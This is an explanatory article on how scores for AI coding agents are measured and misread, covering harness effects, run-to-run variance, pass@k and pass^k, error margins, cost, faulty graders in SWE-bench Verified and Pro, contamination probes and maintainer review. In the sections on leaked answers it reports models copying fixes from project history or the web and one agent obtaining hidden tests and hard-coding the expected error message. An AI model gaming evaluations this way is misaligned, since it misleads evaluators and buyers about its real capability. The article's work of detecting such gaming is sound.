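Running out of context can also lower an agent's score. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, using a model with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The first configuration sent the full conversation in order and solved 43 of 169 tasks. The second solved 72 by shortening old tool results and intervening when the model repeated itself or stalled. Shortening would help less with a larger window.

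A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can also lower the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who gets a surprisingly low score should check the adapter before attributing the score to the model.

### The same agent, run ten times

An agent's score varies even when the tester changes nothing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending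 on the combination.

Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the likeliest token, because of tiny rounding differences that depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. A temperature of zero can also lower a model's score. DeepSWE-preview, a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness.

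Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one Django task, the agent had to add a method to the `Paginator` class. At zero temperature, the model Qwen3-32B began two runs with the same 93 tokens. It then searched for the class in one file in the first run, but searched a whole directory to check the source code in the second. In the first run, the agent put the new method where it broke the file's syntax, and in the second it produced a correct patch.

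Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a tester needs to detect a real improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the improvement, their figures follow the usual formula

*n* ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 10-point improvement may show up in a single run.

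The models in the study solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. The leading models now solve nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so their scores on it probably vary less. The study's figures are a better guide to how much scores vary on harder benchmarks, where the leading models score closer to the middle of the scale.

### Success at least once, or every time

An average also hides whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Two other measures bring this out. One is pass@*k*, the measure used for HumanEval, which estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The other is pass^*k*, which estimates the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded,

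pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

and the benchmark's score is again the average over its tasks.

If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at a task and *k* = 2, there are ten ways to pick two of the attempts. Only one of these pairs consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. A quicker method treats the success rate as exactly 0.6, which gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. With few attempts, this method on average underestimates pass@2 and overestimates pass^2.

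Pass@*k* is the right measure when there is a reliable way to pick out a correct result, such as a thorough set of tests or a developer willing to compare several patches. Without one, a user can't benefit from the correct attempt. Pass@*k* also suits a safety team worried about misuse, since an attacker may need only one success in many tries. Pass^*k* suits work that an agent repeats unsupervised, such as updating a company's software packages every night, where each failure causes trouble. For a single attempt that a developer will review, the average success rate, pass@1, is enough.

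A model's pass@5 and pass^5 can be far apart. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% in the harness used to train it. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% in a different harness.

With the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, DeepSWE-preview would have had a pass@5 of about 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Further attempts make little difference on either kind.

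### How uncertain a score is

A score therefore has two sources of random error: which tasks are in the benchmark and how the agent's attempts at them happen to turn out. Whether both matter depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 66 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and scores 50%. Its success rate has a variance of 0.15 across tasks, and its results have an average variance of 0.10 across attempts at the same task. These add up to 0.25, the total variance of any pass-or-fail result that averages 50%.

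If the claim is about tasks of this kind in general, the 66 tasks are only a sample, and both sources count. The standard error is

√((0.15 + 0.10/5) / 66) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points.

If the claim is only about these exact tasks, the choice of tasks no longer matters, and the standard error is

√(0.10 / (5 × 66)) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it puts the agent's success rate between about 40% and 60% on tasks of this kind, and between about 47% and 53% on these 66 tasks. A common mistake is to treat the 330 attempts as independent, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. That is too small for tasks of this kind in general and too large for these 66.

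More attempts reduce only the second source of error. Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error for tasks in general would be 4.8 points. To halve the original standard error of 5.1 points, the tester would need four times as many tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, which isn't true of a benchmark whose makers looked for tasks that models fail.

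A tester can estimate both variances from the results if each task has at least two attempts. For a task with *c* successes in *n* attempts, the variance between attempts is *c*(*n* − *c*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), which is 0.3 for three successes in five. Averaging this over all tasks gives the within-task variance. To get the between-task variance, the tester divides the within-task variance by *n* and subtracts the result from the variance of the tasks' observed success rates.

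### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents are compared, many of the same tasks are usually hard for both. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. If *s* is the standard deviation of those differences over *N* tasks, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*N*.

Suppose a second agent attempts the same 66 tasks, its results have the same variances as the first agent's, and the two agents' true success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. If the tester treated the scores as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, the difference between them would have a standard error of 7.2 points. Pairing the results, by taking the difference between the agents on each task, reduces the standard error to 3.9 points. An 8-point lead would then be fairly good evidence of a real difference, though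 it would look like chance without pairing. Pairing requires the results for each task, so testers should publish them along with the overall score.

For example, in Arjmandi's study, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the same 80 tasks in Anthropic's own harness and in deepagents, which isn't tied to one company's models. It scored 48.8% in the first and 50.0% in the second, a difference of −1.25 points. Arjmandi estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of those differences ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points.

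Eighty tasks are too few to tell whether the harnesses are equally good or either one is better by several points. The average may also hide opposite effects, since Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest tasks. However, Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, and searching finished results for patterns tends to turn up some that are due to chance. Arjmandi says the finding needs a new experiment designed to test it.

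### What a solved task costs

Agents with similar scores can differ greatly in price. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were nearly level on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but according to Terminal-Bench, Sol cost about 40% less and used about 50% fewer tokens. Its average price per token must therefore have been about a fifth higher. Sol also took more steps than Fable 5 despite costing less, so the number of steps is not a reliable measure of cost. The saving is harder to judge on version 4.0 because Fable 5 scored 7 points higher.

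When success rates differ, a better measure is the cost per solved task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On LoLBench, Opus 5 cost about $109 per solved task in Claude Code and $311 in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved only one task out of 100 in OpenCode, at $0.50 per attempt, or $50 per solved task. In Claude Code it solved none. At such low success rates, the cost per solved task depends mostly on luck, and paying for more attempts won't help with tasks the model can't do.

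The calculation has to include failed attempts, which tend to cost more than successful ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run. In the same experiment, changing the harness affected some models' token use more than others'. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses tested.

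The start-up Runta ran the largest cost comparison, testing 22 harnesses with five open models on 62 terminal tasks, for a total of 27,280 runs. KIberblick's *Welcher Coding-Agent passt zu welchem Modell?* (2026) reports that the model accounted for 92.8% of the variation in cost. With the same model, the most expensive harness still cost between 1.8 and 5 times as much per task as the cheapest. A buyer should therefore choose the model first, then compare harnesses for that model.

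Published costs can be less exact than they look. Arjmandi corrected a token-counting error in an earlier version of the study, but 58 runs on the Anthropic account still had no usage record. Depending on which harness those runs belonged to, deepagents could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own harness.

Most published cost figures are also incomplete. The costs in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* are based on the price per token, with discounts for cached text. They leave out subscriptions, which many developers use instead, and the cost of machines and supervision. If a developer spends an hour finding out that a patch is wrong, that hour may well cost more than the tokens.

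### A checklist for a published score

- Which version of the benchmark is it, and did the agent attempt every task?
- Which model, harness and reasoning effort produced the score? If two entries differ in more than one of these, the gap between them can't be credited to any single one.
- What were the limits on time, memory and tokens, and how many attempts ended because of them?
- Could the agent use the internet, and did anyone check the successful attempts for copied answers?
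- How many attempts did the agent make at each task, and is the score their average, the best of them, or the share of tasks solved every time?
- Does the margin of error apply to these exact tasks or to similar tasks in general, and is the lead clearly larger than it?
- Does the cost include failed attempts?

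## Checking for faulty graders and leaked answers

A score can be misleading even if the tester records every setting and runs many attempts. The grader may reject correct work or accept incomplete work. The model may remember the solution from training (contamination), or the agent may find it during the attempt (answer retrieval). These faults need separate checks, because even perfectly fair grading doesn't show whether a correct patch came from reasoning, memory or a website.

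| Fault | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct work | Too low | Compare the instructions with the tests on tasks that strong models fail |
| The grader accepts incomplete work | Too high | Give the grader patches with known gaps |
| The model remembers the solution | Too high | Ask the model to reproduce the solution without showing it the code |
| The agent finds the solution | Too high | Read the trajectories, then rerun the tasks with the solution out of reach |

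### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the issue didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

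One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint. In the issue, a user asks for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The maintainers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the hidden tests import it, so unless the patch contains a function with that name, Python stops with an error before running any of them. An agent could make pyreverse draw correct diagrams and still score 0. The task stayed in the benchmark even though SWE-bench's creators had tried to remove tasks like this and three reviewers had checked it for OpenAI in 2024.

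In a SymPy task, the tests cover more than the description does. The function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The agent sees only one issue, which is that the function misses *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, for example when *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17. But the maintainers' pull request closed three issues about this function, and its tests check all three fixes. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

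Other benchmarks have the same problem with their hardest tasks. When the Terminal-Bench team gathered difficult tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, its reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest ones as broken. In GAIA2, a test of general-purpose assistants, a background program never sent the events the agent was supposed to respond to, so every attempt timed out.

### From 138 tasks to 500

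The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it covered, or 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen those tasks because o3 struggled with them, and unfair tests are one reason a model struggles, so this rate can't be extended to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The audit established faults in 82 of the 500, or 16.4%.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, since this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject correct patches, unless o3 remembered the expected answers. But an audit of difficult tasks would mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because lenient tests make a task easier.

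These numbers also give a rough ceiling of 83.6%, the score of a model that solved every task except the 82. The best score at the time of the audit was just below that, at 80.9%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed names such as `get_annotation` from the project's naming conventions or memorized them in training, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The right explanation can't be determined from the score alone, and each would lead to a different view of the model.

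In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified were faulty. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the share would be 10%.

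The higher estimate implies a pool of about 143 hard tasks, nearly the same number as OpenAI examined, so most of the gap between 10% and 16.4% comes from the share of those tasks that reviewers faulted. Chance doesn't easily explain the difference, because with a sample of 40, the 35% could be off by about 15 points, which still leaves it short of 59.4%. Brand and Denain weren't lenient either, since they rejected one task because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. The more likely reason is that six engineers per task, with another team checking any problem that one of them reported, notice problems that a smaller review misses. OpenAI's figure is the better one to use, though as a minimum.

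### Solutions remembered from training

OpenAI began to suspect contamination after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter may have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2". It was added in 4.1, so the model evidently knew Django's release notes. An unfair test like this one measures memory, because a model that has seen the fix can pass and an equally capable model that hasn't will probably fail.

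To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the tested model to reveal details that the model could produce only if the task had been in its training data. GPT-5 could reword its questions, change the tested model's general instructions and supply the opening words of an answer. After each turn, a separate model judged how much new and specific information the tested model had revealed, and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".

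GPT-5 had the answer when it asked its questions and could easily have revealed it, so another judge checked the strong cases for leaked hints. OpenAI's staff then read the examples that the company published.

All three models remembered details of benchmark tasks. Given a fragment of an issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the change in a Django patch, which makes a login function return early if the username or password is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by an Astropy fix and quoted the changed code word for word, including a comment. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash provided details of the issue and the patch, including the line numbers. A good programmer might work out that patch, which changes the end of a regular expression, but nobody could work out its line numbers from a task ID.

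The probe doesn't show how much memory raised any model's score, because OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks for each model. It also left out reasoning models, which set the record scores. A clean result would prove little, because a model that can't recite a patch may still recognise the right parameter name. OpenAI does say that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they had the information that the issue left out.

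### SWE-bench Pro under the same scrutiny

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's probe had found less contamination in Pro, and no model had produced a complete patch word for word. A few months later, OpenAI audited Pro too, and it published the results after mid-June 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its Coding Agent Index by then.

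An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the benchmark's 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex explored each repository, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

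Some of the tests enforced details that the instructions didn't give, and others covered so little that incomplete work could pass. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others misled the model. One task asks the agent to write out entries from a table of contents. The examples in its instructions begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails. The lists of requirements that were meant to make Pro's tests fair evidently introduced new mistakes.

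The 30% and 59.4% figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, and the comparable figure for Verified is 16.4%. Even without the tasks whose main fault was a lenient test (4.1% of the benchmark by one route and 9.4% by the other), about a quarter of Pro's tasks were unfair to a model that did the work properly. If those tasks were truly impossible, no model could score much above 77%, but the best reported score was 80.3%.

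### Datacurve's audit and Scale AI's revision

Datacurve had raised similar complaints in May, when it released DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that Pro's graders accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's graders.

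One attempt was rejected because the tests tried to import a private helper function that the maintainers had rewritten. The agent had instead put the same logic directly where the program needed it. The `get_annotation` example had the same problem, which this benchmark tries to prevent by supplying new names.

VentureBeat gives a total error rate of about a third, which is correct if both figures are shares of all the attempts reviewed. In that case, the grader's mistakes lowered Pro scores by about 15 points on average. The estimate is based on only 30 tasks and one model's judgement, and Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's. But Datacurve published its tasks and trajectories, so others can check the work. OpenAI, using a different method, also found that Pro's graders are often too strict.

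Scale AI, where Deng and colleagues built Pro, has not confirmed Datacurve's figures and doesn't seem to have answered OpenAI's audit directly. Its closest reply is SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revised public set released on 22 September 2026. V2 has 642 tasks instead of 731, runs the agent offline, and grades its work in a fresh container. Scale reports that all 642 reference solutions pass.

That last check would not have caught the pylint fault, because the reference solution always has the function names the tests expect. V2 has only 89 fewer tasks, whereas OpenAI's reviewers objected to at least 200. Scale may have repaired many of the others, but a passing reference solution isn't evidence that it did.

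A stricter method is to test the grader on several kinds of patch. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 new tasks in 87 open-source projects. As in Terminal-Bench, the reference solution must get full marks and doing nothing must get none. Nearly half of the tasks also come with patches that the grader has to classify correctly. An alternative patch solves the problem by another route, a lazy one does part of the work, and an adversarial one is designed to pass without solving the problem. An alternative patch would have exposed the `get_annotation` problem before any model attempted the task. Someone has to write these patches, which is probably why the other tasks lack them.

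### Solutions found during the attempt

SWE-bench Pro's containers originally held each project's full history, including the commit that fixed the bug. In Datacurve's sample, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 found that commit and copied it in more than 12% of their attempts. Copied solutions made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix, and Gemini models did in about 1% of attempts. In March 2026, a user of mini-SWE-agent had reported a copying rate of 21% for Opus 4.6 on 100 Pro tasks.

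The web is a bigger source of answers than the project's history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study by Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. An auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro, without knowing which had passed, and decided whether the model had retrieved a known answer. The model had done so in 63% of its successful attempts. In 57% of all attempts, it found the merged fix or the repaired file online, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history. The 9% is close to Datacurve's figure, so most of the difference between the two studies comes from the web.

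Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter setup that removed each project's history until grading and blocked network access except to the services that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Retrieved solutions accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's score, or about 55 of its 87 points. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of them without the answer. Reading trajectories can show how often an agent retrieves solutions, but measuring how much this raises its score requires a second run without access to them.

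Jain also compared the setups on SWE-bench Multilingual, where leaks changed the models' ranking. The table shows some of the results, using the highest reasoning effort listed for each model.

| Model | Standard setup | Strict setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

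Composer 2.5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the standard setup but behind both in the strict one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from about 15 points to 6, so more than half of the apparent improvement depended on access that the strict setup removed.

Cursor has an interest in these results because its products compete with Claude Code and it favours benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model had the largest drop on Pro, and Jain says Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard Pro score as reliable. Cursor would probably not have published that if it only wanted a flattering comparison.

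Opus 4.6's results are harder to explain. Two other sources found it copying from project histories, yet in Cursor's tests it lost less than a point on either benchmark. It may have been able to solve the same tasks without copying. The harness may also have made a difference, since the original SWE-agent hid the history from the model and mini-SWE-agent did not. Prompts matter too. Jain found more attempts at reward hacking when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. A retrieval rate therefore depends on the setup as well as the model.

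Some agents seem to start looking for an answer after realizing that one must exist. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. In a clear case of reward hacking, another agent obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the exact error message they expected.

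Looking up an existing fix can be legitimate. A developer with a bug would be glad to learn that the project fixed it last year. But if an agent copied its solution, a buyer learns nothing about how it will handle a new bug in private code. Leaks can also change which product looks best. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE because models had copied solutions, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

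### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Remembering and finding solutions | Outsiders can't check the graders or repeat the test |
| Fresh tasks | Remembering solutions, for a while | Constant work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| An isolated environment | Finding solutions | The agent loses resources that a developer would have |
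| Review of trajectories | Credit for solutions the agent found | Time, and reliance on the reviewer's judgement |

Private tasks protect best against leaked answers, but outsiders can't inspect them. Nobody outside Scale AI can check Pro's 276 private tasks for faults such as a missing function name, and OpenAI and Datacurve could audit only public tasks. They found so many faults there that a private benchmark should be trusted only as far as its builder's own checks justify. Pigott compromises by releasing 24 tasks with their graders and keeping 76 private. Readers can inspect the 24 but have to assume that the rest are similar.

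Anyone can inspect new tasks once they are published, but later models may also train on them. Datacurve put the whole DeepSWE dataset online in May 2026, when its tasks were new, so a model trained after that may have seen them. Benchmarks that collect new issues automatically can keep supplying fresh tasks for longer, but they leave little time for the kind of review that found the faults in Verified.

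Isolating the environment need not make bug-repair tests much less realistic. Opus 4.6's score barely changed in Cursor's strict setup, which suggests that an agent can do these tasks well enough without the web. The loss of realism would be much greater for the Terminal-Bench tasks that depend on downloading software or reading documentation. It also makes sense to remove no more history than necessary. Cursor deletes all of it, while Epoch AI deletes only what came after the issue, so its agents can still look up when and why an earlier developer wrote a line. Even in an isolated environment, the fix may leak through a service that supplies software packages, if it offers a later version of the project under test. SWE-bench-Live hid later package versions for another reason, and the same precaution would help here.

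Reviewing trajectories lets the agent keep all its tools. Terminal-Bench uses this method and also has an agent try to cheat on each task before release. The reviewer is usually another language model, which can make mistakes. It can also only catch what appears in the trajectory, and an agent that remembers a patch doesn't need to search for or download it. Review can still overturn a result. In September 2026, someone who had submitted a score of 570 out of 731 on Deng and colleagues' benchmark asked Scale not to publish it, partly because 371 of the results contained traces of later code or public tests.

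In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would contain audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score is the most useful part, because it takes almost no extra work once an audit has identified the faulty tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, each model's results would be reported with and without the 82 tasks. A high score on those 82 would be a reason to look for memorised or copied solutions.

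A company testing agents on its own repositories can prevent leaked answers more easily. None of its past fixes are online, so it only has to remove the later commit history from the containers. It still has to check its graders, and its developers are well placed to do that because they know which details of the original fix mattered and which were one person's choice.

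## Judging whether the code is good enough to merge

Even a grader with none of these faults checks only what a program does when it runs. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a pull request also reads the code, because someone will have to understand and change it later.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it wherever the program prints a warning. The maintainers want every line of a multi-line warning to go through the function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error, where the function also writes. The printed text is the same either way, so tests of the program's output cannot detect the difference. But if a developer later changes the function to write to a file, the file will contain only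 the first line of each warning.

Tests of behaviour also miss code that is hard to read, edits unrelated to the request, and new functions that duplicate existing ones. Gorinova and colleagues write that an agent can pass every test while damaging the codebase in ways a reviewer would reject immediately.

### Testing the agent's tests

Developers usually add tests to a pull request, and those tests help catch later edits that break the change. SWE-bench doesn't score the tests an agent writes. FrontierCode, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they should fail. If they pass there, they don't detect the problem the agent was asked to fix.

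This check is quick and needs no human judgement, but a poor test can satisfy it. On the old jsonschema code, any test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` fails because the function doesn't exist yet, whatever else the test checks.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring a good test to accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. Its 619 tasks have an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches each, from various models and harnesses. A test that fits only one way of solving the problem will reject some of the correct patches. However, the labels come from the original tasks' official graders, and more than half of the tasks are from SWE-bench Pro, where some graders are faulty. A good test will therefore sometimes lose marks for disagreeing with a faulty grader.

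### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

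The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards something they could merge.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 randomly chosen patches from the original human developers. The projects had merged all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected ones must have been close. The decision to merge evidently depends partly on who reviews the patch and when.

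### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If METR had compared the raw acceptance rate with the test score, it would have blamed the agents for strictness that human patches also faced. It therefore calculated

normalised score = (share of tasks with an accepted patch) / 0.68.

A model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would get a normalised score of 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. METR counted every AI patch that failed the tests as rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of those tasks, which suggests that METR's approach was reasonable.

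On average, the normalised maintainer score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that about 23%, or 34% after normalising, also satisfied a maintainer. Using the normalised figure, about four in ten of the patches that passed weren't good enough to merge, though METR gives the share as roughly half in its summary.

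The size of the gap is less certain than its standard error suggests. The 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its error margins. The gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. Dividing the agents' scores by this rate also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes do, the agents' normalised scores are too high. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches and judged them more leniently, which would make the agents' normalised scores too low. None of this seems likely to remove the gap, and METR got a similar result when it counted any patch at least 80% of the way to mergeable as a success.

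### Reasons for rejection, and a doubtful trend

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Other patches broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, so part of the gap comes from ordinary bugs that the tests missed.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without doing what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

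METR also found weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer scores is widening. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model in the study that hadn't been the best available at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the trend was reversed.

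The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. METR asked reviewers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files before the review, and both choices favoured the agents.

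The study covers one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leading models now pass nearly all of Verified's tests, but METR's data can't show how many of their passing patches a maintainer would merge.

### How FrontierCode scores a patch

Reviewing patches by hand is slow, and every new model needs a new round of reviews. For FrontierCode, a benchmark Cognition released in June 2026, maintainers instead wrote down their standards in advance. Cognition worked with more than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects. They spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks.

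The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, but has to infer from the code much of what the maintainer wants.

| Question | How FrontierCode checks |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | It runs hidden tests, which a language model may adapt to the agent's code |
| Does the project still build and pass its style checks? | It runs the project's own commands |
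| Do the agent's tests detect the problem? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch stay within the request? | It limits the files and number of lines the agent may change |
| Is the code well written? | A language model compares it with a written standard |

Adapting the tests deals with faults like the missing `get_annotation` function in the pylint task, because the language model can change the name in the test to match the one the agent chose. But the model might also weaken a test by mistake.

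Each criterion has a weight, and maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. If *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* if the patch meets every blocker, and 0 otherwise.

The next table applies this rule, with invented weights, to three imagined patches for the jsonschema task. Patch B handles long warnings the way Claude Opus 4.8 did.

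| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings print correctly (blocker) | 0.40 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests still pass (blocker) | 0.20 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Whole messages use the new function (blocker) | 0.15 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The agent's tests fail on the old code | 0.10 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No unrelated changes | 0.10 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
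| Clear code | 0.05 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Weighted sum | | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| **FrontierCode score** | | **0.90** | **0** | **0.75** |

A grader that only tested the program's output would accept all three patches. FrontierCode gives Patch B no credit, even though Patch B is tidier than Patch C in every other respect.

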